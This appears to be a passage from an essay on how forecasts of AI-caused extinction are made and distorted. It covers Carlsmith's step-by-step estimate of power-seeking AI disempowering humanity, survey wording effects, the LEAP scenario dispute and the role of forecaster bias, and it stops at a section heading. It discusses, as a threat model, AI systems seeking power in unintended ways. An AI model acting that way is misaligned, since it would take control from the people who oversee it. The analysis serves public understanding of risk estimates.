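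The survey had no comparison group. Nobody heard the same arguments without the vivid details, or an equally skilful speaker on the other side. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so any of them who left unconvinced are missing from the results. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the two researchers were the speaker and the moderator.

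An experiment could randomly assign people to hear the arguments either plainly or with added details that don't support the conclusion, such as the name of the laboratory that makes the virus. If the second group gave higher estimates, the difference would measure the effect of those details.

### Multiplying the steps

Splitting a story into steps is the obvious protection against the conjunction fallacy, since it forces a forecaster to count everything that has to happen. The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. Five steps at 50% each give the whole story a 3% chance, while five steps at 80% give it a 33% chance.

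Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this method in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically, with advanced abilities, becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
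| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that is unsafe but still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

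In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Modest changes are enough to double the total, which would be 10% if the first five figures were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%.

Yudkowsky calls the error in estimates of this kind the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be higher. Yudkowsky also thinks people are reluctant to put any step close to 100% and forget other routes to the same result.

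Ignoring what earlier steps reveal can cause a very large error. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 3%. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%. A forecaster who accounted for the earlier steps would give the first one 50%, the second 82%, and the last three about 90% each, because every step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control.

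Carlsmith avoided this error in his calculation by using conditional figures, but it is harder to know whether he avoided it when judging each step. For the fifth step, he had to imagine a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world would have strong evidence that their safeguards were failing, but also a strong reason to shut the systems down. His total also leaves out anything after 2070 and disasters in which people deliberately use AI to do harm.

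Yudkowsky's criticism does not show that the true probability is high, and Silver's forecast is only one miss. A forecaster who stops multiplying the probabilities of the steps and judges the story as a whole again risks the conjunction fallacy.

The method can also produce alarming results. Suppose humanity will be safe only if companies learn to control their systems, competitors don't cut corners, governments enforce the rules, nobody steals a dangerous model, and all this continues for decades. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, multiplying them gives a 33% chance of safety and a 67% chance of disaster. Like the others, this calculation can go wrong by treating the conditions as independent. A world with competent governments probably also has better security, so the true chance of safety would be higher than 33%. Whether the chain should describe safety or disaster depends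 on how the safeguards work. If any one of them would be enough to prevent a disaster, they must all fail for it to happen, and multiplying the chances of failure gives a low risk. If humanity needs every one of them, a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, and the risk can be high even when each safeguard will probably hold.

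## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A forecaster's estimate changes when steps are added or removed, and also when the question is asked in a different form. In one survey, the public's estimates of the chance of human extinction fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. AI researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI differ by decades depending on whether they are asked about tasks or jobs.

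### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates about some of the same dangers. Their median estimates were a 5% chance that humans will go extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI will cause it. The tournament's superforecasters had given 1% and 0.38%, and its specialists 6% and 3%, so the graduates' answers fell between those of the two groups.

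The Institute then put the question differently to people from the same sample. It first showed them ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), lightning killing a given person in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each disaster. Their median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the earlier answers given as percentages.

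The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the fall. The examples may have worked as anchors, like the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than a given baby becoming president has to write odds lower than 1 in 10 million. Percentages also have anchors, since most people type a whole number and the smallest one above zero is 1%. People are also used to percentages for uncertain events such as elections, and to odds for very unlikely ones such as winning a lottery. Researchers could separate these causes by giving one group the same examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group odds with only everyday examples, such as a die landing on five.

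If one set of answers looks absurd, the other can still be wrong. A rough check is possible for extinction from any cause. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The graduates' answers in odds were more than a thousand times lower than that, and their answers in percentages were about 640 times higher. Humans are safer than most mammals because they live in more places, but they have also built nuclear weapons, so the answers in odds look much too low. The 5% answer could be right only if new dangers have made extinction hundreds of times more likely for humans than for other mammals, which some specialists believe. There is no such check for extinction by AI, because no species has ever faced it.

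The ratio between the graduates' estimates changed much less than the estimates themselves. Their median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes when they answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. These are medians of separate questions, so the match is only approximate, but it suggests that people can compare two dangers more reliably than they can estimate how likely either is.

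### Whether experts would do the same

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers also gave a median of 5% for the chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Katja Grace, who leads that survey, thinks it unlikely that they meant a much smaller number. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she reasons that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1 instead of 5. Many researchers also typed much higher figures, and it would be odd if those were all clumsy attempts to express a tiny chance. As of October 2025, Grace knew of no other survey that had found the effect of asking for odds.

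Grace's argument about whole numbers depends on people having a figure in mind before anyone asks, and the college graduates probably didn't. Their median was also 5%, yet people from the same sample then gave odds of one in millions. They may have meant only that extinction was possible but unlikely, and chosen a number to express this on whichever scale the question used.

Her argument about people who have thought about the subject is stronger. The survey asked researchers how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If thinking about rare events usually made people lower their estimates, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" should have given lower estimates. Their estimates were similar or somewhat higher. But people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which would raise this group's estimates.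 Everyone in the group also answered in percentages, so the comparison does not show whether another format would have changed their answers.

The answer format did affect professionals in another field. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor reported in 2000 that forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged patients less likely to harm someone when the answer scale had finer divisions among small probabilities. Judging such risks was part of these clinicians' work, though in the study they were judging individual patients from short descriptions and not repeating a settled view.

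AI specialists and superforecasters may be affected less than the college graduates, because many of them already had opinions about the risk and superforecasters work with probabilities regularly. But the effect on the public was so large that a far weaker one would still matter. If asking for odds divided the specialists' estimates by 600 instead of 600,000, their 3% estimate for extinction by AI would become 1 in 20,000. The Institute has since worked on how to forecast very small probabilities, but nobody seems to have published a test of the odds question on AI specialists.

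### When 50% means "don't know"

People often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues wrote in 2002 that this habit produces too many answers of exactly 50% when people can give any number they like. Showing people a numbered scale from 0 to 100% reduces the problem, perhaps because it makes them think in numbers instead of phrases.

When people answer 50% because they don't know, they shift the mean more than the median. Suppose that 75 of 100 researchers give extinction by AI a 4% chance, and the other 25 have no idea and say 50%. The median is 4% but the mean is 15.5%. Researchers' real answers in 2023 had a similar pattern, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the general question about extinction. A minority who were alarmed would produce the same figures, so the pattern does not show that the high answers meant "don't know". It is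 still a reason not to quote the mean as what a typical researcher believes.

The audience at the Harvard book talk answered a question adapted from the same survey, but their mean answer was about 50% even before the talk. Kestin and Soares think this is partly because the audience chose to attend and because AI had advanced in the more than two years since the researchers answered. The audience also picked from a list of ranges, whereas the researchers typed a number. Audience members with no opinion could have picked the range around 50%, but their answers aren't enough to separate this effect from the other causes.

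### Four questions about the same disaster

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey of AI researchers, deliberately varied the wording of its questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Each received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, and nearly all also answered a broader question about how AI would turn out in the long run. The table combines these results with the averages in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

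| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causing the same | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causing the same within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outdo humans at every task | 5% | 9% | 38% |

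The researchers gave a higher figure for extinction through loss of control of AI than for extinction caused by AI in any way, although the second includes the first. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody gave inconsistent answers. The same was true in Tversky and Kahneman's Istanbul experiment. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture, as support theory predicts when someone spells out a general description in more detail.

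The question about an "extremely bad" outcome produced the lowest mean, though its wording should have produced one of the highest, because it covers other disasters besides extinction and assumes that very powerful AI will exist. For this question, unlike the others, researchers had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. A person who has already given 25% to "on balance good" and 20% to "neutral" has less left for catastrophe, while someone asked only about extinction doesn't have to assign probabilities to other outcomes.

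Grace argues that the finding of a median of at least 5% is robust because all four questions gave medians of 5% or 10%. The finding is robust to changes in what the question describes. But all four questions asked for percentages, so their agreement is no evidence of what researchers would say if asked for odds.

The wording also leaves it unclear which disaster the researchers had in mind. Grace wrote the questions to include a permanent loss of human power because she was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity. She accepts that this makes it hard to tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and suspects that the share is low. The tournament's figures of 0.38% and 3% were for extinction by 2100. They therefore differ from the researchers' 5% in the disaster and period covered, as well as in who made the forecasts.

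Answers are even harder to compare when the questions don't ask for a probability. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. 36% agreed. A researcher who gives such a catastrophe a 5% chance could reasonably answer either way, depending on what she thinks "plausible" means. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers who could name their main worry in their own words. Only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. People may answer an open question with the problems they deal with every day and still give a worrying number when asked directly about extinction.

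### Optimists who fear disaster

The same survey answers can support opposite headlines. In the 2023 survey, 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the 68%, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 = 33%) were in both groups. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

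Advocates can correctly quote the same survey as showing that two thirds of AI researchers are optimistic or that most of them see a real chance of catastrophe. Either finding alone makes the researchers look more certain than they are. A researcher can be optimistic and still give catastrophe a 5% chance.

### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues also asked in two ways when AI would match people in general. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt.

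An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the combined forecasts have put the date for occupations much later every time.

| When researchers answered | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
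| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from the survey's newest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the analysis used 1,580 researchers' answers. The gap in years is now the smallest on record, mostly because researchers expect everything sooner, but it has not shrunk in proportion. Measured from the date of each survey, the wait for occupations was 3.7 times as long as the wait for tasks in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

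Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those answering about occupations could allow for wars or bans. They also answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a machine replacing a priest or a midwife probably leads people to give a later date. Other respondents may have thought of tasks as desk work and occupations as manual work, or may have ignored the instruction to disregard adoption. Sarma and colleagues write that the occupations question requires AI to be deployed in the economy as well as capable, although the survey told people otherwise, so some respondents surely read it that way too.

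It is unclear which date deserves more trust. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of real obstacles that the task question lets them forget, or it may fix their attention on the job they find hardest to imagine a machine doing. Another result in the 2023 survey supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would need another 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years that researchers gave for all tasks than to the 93 they gave for all occupations. But this result concerns separate areas of AI, and a machine that matched humans in each of them might still be unable to do a whole job, such as running a hospital ward.

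### Asking for a year or for a probability

For each milestone, half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half received a set of years and estimated the probability that the milestone would happen by each. For machines that could do every task, those years were 10, 20 and 40 years away. Someone with a clear view of the future would give the same forecast in both forms, because both describe the same curve of probability over time.

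Researchers who gave years put the 50% date in 2040, 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it in 2057, 34 years away. The difference is easier to see in probabilities. If the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, the two answers imply these chances.

| Time from 2023 | Chance, if the 50% date is 17 years away | Chance, if it is 34 years away |
|---|---|---|
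| 10 years | 33% | 18% |
| 20 years | 56% | 33% |
| 40 years | 80% | 56% |

The same gap appeared in 2016 and 2022. Portfolio gives no figure for it in the newest edition.

Anchoring could explain why researchers give earlier dates when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. A researcher asked for the chance of a milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years may take those years as the normal range for such a forecast and hesitate to give a figure near 100% for any of them. A researcher asked for the years by which the chance reaches 50% and 90% has to reach high probabilities somewhere, and may do so too soon because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The first question would then produce dates that are too late, and the second dates that are too early. Nobody can test this until the milestone arrives.

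AI Impacts averages the answers from both forms to get the dates it publishes, such as 2047. This keeps either form from deciding the result alone, but the average is right only if the two errors roughly cancel out. A commentator could quote 2040 from the same survey to support an early date, or 2116 to support a late one.

Changes between editions are more reliable than any single date, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. If the wording makes every answer too late by a similar amount, subtracting one year's answers from another's removes most of the error. In 2023, even the form of the question that produced later dates gave a forecast of 34 years, less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, so the fall in 2023 reflects a real change in researchers' opinions. The same reasoning applies to the extinction question, whose median answer rose from 5% to 10% between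 2023 and 2024 with the same wording.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into a different problem with LEAP, its monthly survey. One question in the first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer.

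LEAP asked its experts what percentage of the panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published by the Institute in November 2025, reported these answers as probabilities, which made it appear that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

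Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win. Similarly, an expert who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario would write 30%, and so would an expert who thinks that share is only slightly more likely than not.

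The two numbers are related, but converting one into the other requires knowing how far the expert trusts the panel. Let *p* be her probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is

share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose an expert predicts that 23% of the panel will say progress was rapid, and let *p* be her own probability of rapid progress. If she thinks 85% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and 10% would see it where there was none, *p* is about 17%. If she expects 70% and 5%, *p* is about 28%, and if she expects 60% and 20%, it is about 8%. If she expects everyone to be right, *p* is 23%. The Institute asked only for the share, so nobody can work out which of these the experts believed. Some may not have made any such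 calculation, and at least one respondent later said he had simply given his own probability.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the design in a reply to Bouchard. Murphy argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast objectively. The Institute will be able to check the panel's verdict, which lets it reward accurate forecasts. This is a good reason to ask what the panel will say, but most readers wanted to know what the experts themselves thought about AI, and the Institute could have asked for their own probabilities as well.

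After Bouchard and another blogger, titotal, pursued the matter, the Institute had changed the report by early December 2025. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, has the same correction. The new sentence describes the answers accurately, but the probabilities remain unknown because the Institute never asked for them.

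Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already close to human-level AI, and that making it the lowest option would push people's expectations up. Murphy replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, added that the answers didn't look like those of people who found the slow scenario wildly ambitious. Bouchard answered that nobody can measure the effect of wording from one version of a question. She is right, since AI Impacts would have missed the gap between tasks and occupations if it had asked only about tasks. Murphy agreed that wording matters and said the Institute was including tests of it in LEAP.

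## Whether a forecaster's bias discredits the forecast

Critics of AI forecasts often object to the forecasters as well as to the questions they answer. Some sceptics say that people who warn of extinction belong to an excitable subculture or are advertising a product. People who worry reply that the sceptics have money or reputations that depend on AI being harmless. Either charge can be true of someone whose forecast is right, so bias alone does not show that a forecast is wrong, and both sides usually leave out the further steps the argument needs.

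### The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes his claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with Coxon.

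Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low, but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI. The Irish Times reported the forecast as more than 10% by 2030, which seems to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date.

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists hardly asked where these claims came from and assumed that the people who make a technology know it best. He points out that Coxon was a junior researcher and that others had given the same warning for years. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Ball blames the industry for a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and thinks these men now believe it themselves.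 He wants critics to attack this framing more than the probabilities.

Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings may be partly a marketing strategy. She also thinks panic over the forecasts makes the world more dangerous, because frightened people freeze or hand power to whoever promises safety. Panic could do this even if the forecasts were accurate. But like Coxon, she accuses the executives of gambling with other people's lives.

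### Four premises

The full argument for discounting a forecast because of bias has four premises and a conclusion:

1. These forecasters have a bias.
2. It pushes them towards the conclusion they reached.
3. It is large enough to matter.
4. No opposite bias cancels it.
5. So other people should trust the conclusion less.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue in detail that people who warn of extinction are biased. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will reasonably worry that it could do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in the AI safety community, giving a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They add that forecasting as a hobby attracts people who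 already worry about extinction.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement treats extinction risks as one of the world's most important problems, so this is some evidence that the specialists' forecasts reflect the group they belong to. But people also form groups around true beliefs. Cardiologists rarely hear a colleague deny that smoking damages the heart, because the evidence has persuaded nearly all of them. To discredit a group's forecasts, a critic has to show that its members believe more than the evidence supports.

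People who dismiss the risk can also be accused of bias. Superforecasters made their reputations mostly on short-range questions, where it is usually safe to assume that little will change. In the tournament, they underestimated AI's test scores by more than the specialists did. A writer who has spent years mocking fears of AI would also find it embarrassing to change his mind.

It is harder to say how a commercial motive affects a forecast. Warnings of doom can help a company by making its product sound extraordinarily powerful and by encouraging strict rules that may hurt small rivals more. They can also hurt the company by scaring off customers and leading governments to impose limits. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If so, commercial interest lowers the estimates the public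 hears, though this is one person's account of conversations outsiders can't check. Hubinger's incentives are also mixed. His job exists because alignment is a serious problem, which might raise his estimate, but his employer sells AI, and his remark about the missing plan was bad publicity for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the scoring rules in forecasting competitions also push estimates up. Some competitions use the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so her penalty is infinite if she gives an event a probability of zero and it happens. They think a forecaster who is unsure will therefore choose the higher end of her range. But as they accept in a footnote, the rule rewards her for giving the average of the probabilities she considers possible. If she thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, her best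 answer is about 0.5%. If she faced many such risks, about 0.5% of the disasters would happen, so her answer doesn't exaggerate the risk.

Nobody knows how large the bias is. To bring Hubinger's 10% down to 1%, a critic would have to believe that bias had multiplied his odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. A bias that merely doubled his odds would put his unbiased estimate at about 5%, which is still alarming. Similarly, the sceptical superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.38%, against the specialists' 3%, and bias could explain the whole difference only if it had cut the superforecasters' odds to an eighth of what they would otherwise have been.

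According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a track record could not in practice reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

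These numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the other 99 make the difference hard to detect. Someone who collected only the events that a forecaster put at 1% could detect the exaggeration much sooner. If 300 such events were independent and none of them happened, that would be strong evidence against her, because the chance of that would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) if her figure were right. Researchers could therefore find out whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers in general, but not whether she exaggerates the risk of extinction by AI, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern.

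Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but find the reasons less persuasive and set them aside. Their justification is that activists use high estimates to argue for restricting AI, and a government that limits people's freedom owes them a better reason than a forecaster's hunch. That is a sensible rule for deciding who has to produce evidence before a government acts. But anyone estimating the risk needs to look for errors in both directions, because correcting only the upward ones would make the estimate too low. One of their readers replied that uncertainty counts against both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase it.

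### What bias does to a warning

Even if all four premises are true, they support only the conclusion that other people should trust the warning less. They do not show that the danger is small. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning, if the danger is real) / P(warning, if it is not)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 49. If experts are five times as likely to warn of the danger when it is real as when it is not, a warning raises her odds to 5 to 49, or about 9%. If bias makes them only 1.5 times as likely, a warning raises her odds to 1.5 to 49, or about 3%. The bias removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but the reader should still be slightly more worried than before.

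A warning is weaker evidence of danger if some experts would give it whatever the evidence. Suppose 50% of unbiased experts warn when a danger is real and 10% warn when it isn't, so a warning is five times as likely when the danger is real. If 40% of all experts always warn and the rest are unbiased, 70% of the whole group will warn when the danger is real (40% plus half of the remaining 60%), and 46% will warn when it isn't. A warning is then only about 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real.

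The table applies the same rule to reassurances. All the ratios are invented.

| What the reader hears | How the odds change | Her estimate, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| A warning from an unbiased expert | × 5 | 9% |
| A warning from an expert in the biased group | × 1.5 | 3% |
| A warning from someone who always warns | × 1 | 2% |
| A reassurance from an unbiased expert | ÷ 3 | 0.7% |
| A reassurance from an expert with a bias towards calm | ÷ 1.2 | 1.7% |

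A warning is evidence against a danger only if people are less likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. This could happen if, for example, companies warned of catastrophe only when their technology was too weak to sell on its merits. A critic who believes this needs evidence for it beyond showing that the companies are biased.

A forecaster's bias matters less when the forecast goes against it. In the example, the 40% who always warn never reassure, so anyone in the group who does is as credible as an unbiased expert. For the same reason, if an AI company's main bias is towards selling its product, an employee's claim that the product is dangerous deserves more weight than a claim that it is safe.

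Several biased warnings can together be strong evidence if they are independent. Ten such warnings that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would raise a probability of 2% to 54%. But warnings from colleagues who have persuaded one another are not independent, which is the best reason to consider a forecaster's group membership. Similarly, Ball's remark that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing new matters because anyone who already knew that many people at Anthropic feared extinction had little to learn from hearing it again.

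All this applies to testimony, which people believe because of who gives it. The soundness of an argument that readers can check doesn't depend on its author's motives, and rejecting the argument because of those motives is the *genetic fallacy*, judging a claim by its origin. Bias can still affect which arguments people hear. A campaigner who reports only the experiments in which a model misbehaved may describe each one accurately and still leave a false impression of the full set of experiments.

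### Failed predictions of doom

Another reason to distrust warnings about AI is that the many past predictions of the end of civilisation have all been wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the earlier dangers that many people expected to destroy civilisation. It dates the first popular prediction of this kind to the aftermath of the First World War. Before then, inventors and intellectuals had hardly worried about civilisation ending. Some Victorian writers feared that Britain would run out of coal, but the public took little notice.

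Palladium treats the similar spread of these fears as a sign of a common pattern, but accepts that the reasoning behind each prediction should be judged separately. Advances in weapons are a simple explanation for the timing. Victorians had little reason to fear that technology would end civilisation, because no weapon could do it. By 1918, people had seen machine guns and poison gas, and could reasonably expect worse.

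Past forecasts have failed in different ways, and some were plainly wrong. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million, far fewer than he predicted, largely because farmers grew much more food than he expected.

Some forecasters have been right about a danger but overestimated its scale. Writers between the wars predicted that bombers would destroy cities and that the next war would end civilisation. Bombers did destroy cities, and the Second World War killed several times as many people as the first, but civilisation survived. According to Palladium, the fear of such a war helped to create the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the great powers' warships, but neither prevented the war.

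Some warnings may have helped to prevent the disasters they predicted. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful radiation from the sun. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out. In 2009, a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world without that agreement and found that two thirds of the ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. It would therefore be a mistake to count the 1974 warning as a failed forecast because the disaster did not happen.

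The evidence about nuclear war is less clear. In December 1960, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was a certainty that, without an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons, some bombs would go off within ten years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, and many countries signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. No country used a nuclear weapon in war during that decade. But the arms race continued, so the treaties may deserve little of the credit. Snow was overconfident, though a war could easily have started during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

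A list of failed predictions is also incomplete. When a warning comes true, as engineers' warnings did when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, people soon remember it as evidence of negligence rather than as a prophecy of doom.

Even taken at face value, a record of failed predictions of technological doom does not imply that the next danger is tiny. A simple rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After five failed predictions, the rule gives the sixth a one in seven chance of coming true, and after fifty it gives the next about 2%. Neither figure is a serious estimate for AI, because the rule treats the cases as alike and assumes at the start that any rate is equally likely. The answer also depends on which predictions one counts, and that choice is subjective, for example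 whether to include religious predictions of the Last Judgment. Predictions about nuclear war and global warming cannot yet be counted as failures.

The historical record could never include a fulfilled prediction of human extinction, because no one would survive to record it. But most of the famous predictions of doom were of famine or war, which would have left survivors, so their failure is evidence that people exaggerate such disasters. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Ehrlich's famine forecast was wrong about farming, and the main dispute about AI is whether people will be able to control it.

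### Specialists and superforecasters

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability given to extinction by AI by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The specialists also disagreed among themselves. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of them gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

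The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe four months of discussion in which neither side materially changed the other's views. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the result can't be used to embarrass them.

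Two of their findings support this account. People who strongly believed in the risk from AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates would be. The first finding can be explained without bias, because someone who fears only superintelligent AI, as Hubinger does, has no reason to give an extreme forecast for the next few years. The second is a mistake, but it concerns other people's opinions rather than AI.

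The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who were best at predicting one another's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This may not support the sceptics, because people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose opinion is close to the typical one will predict the others well. If the typical estimate was low, people with low estimates would have had an advantage whether or not they were right. Accuracy on the tournament questions that have resolved doesn't favour either side, because it was unrelated to estimates of long-run risk.

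### The follow-up with 22 people

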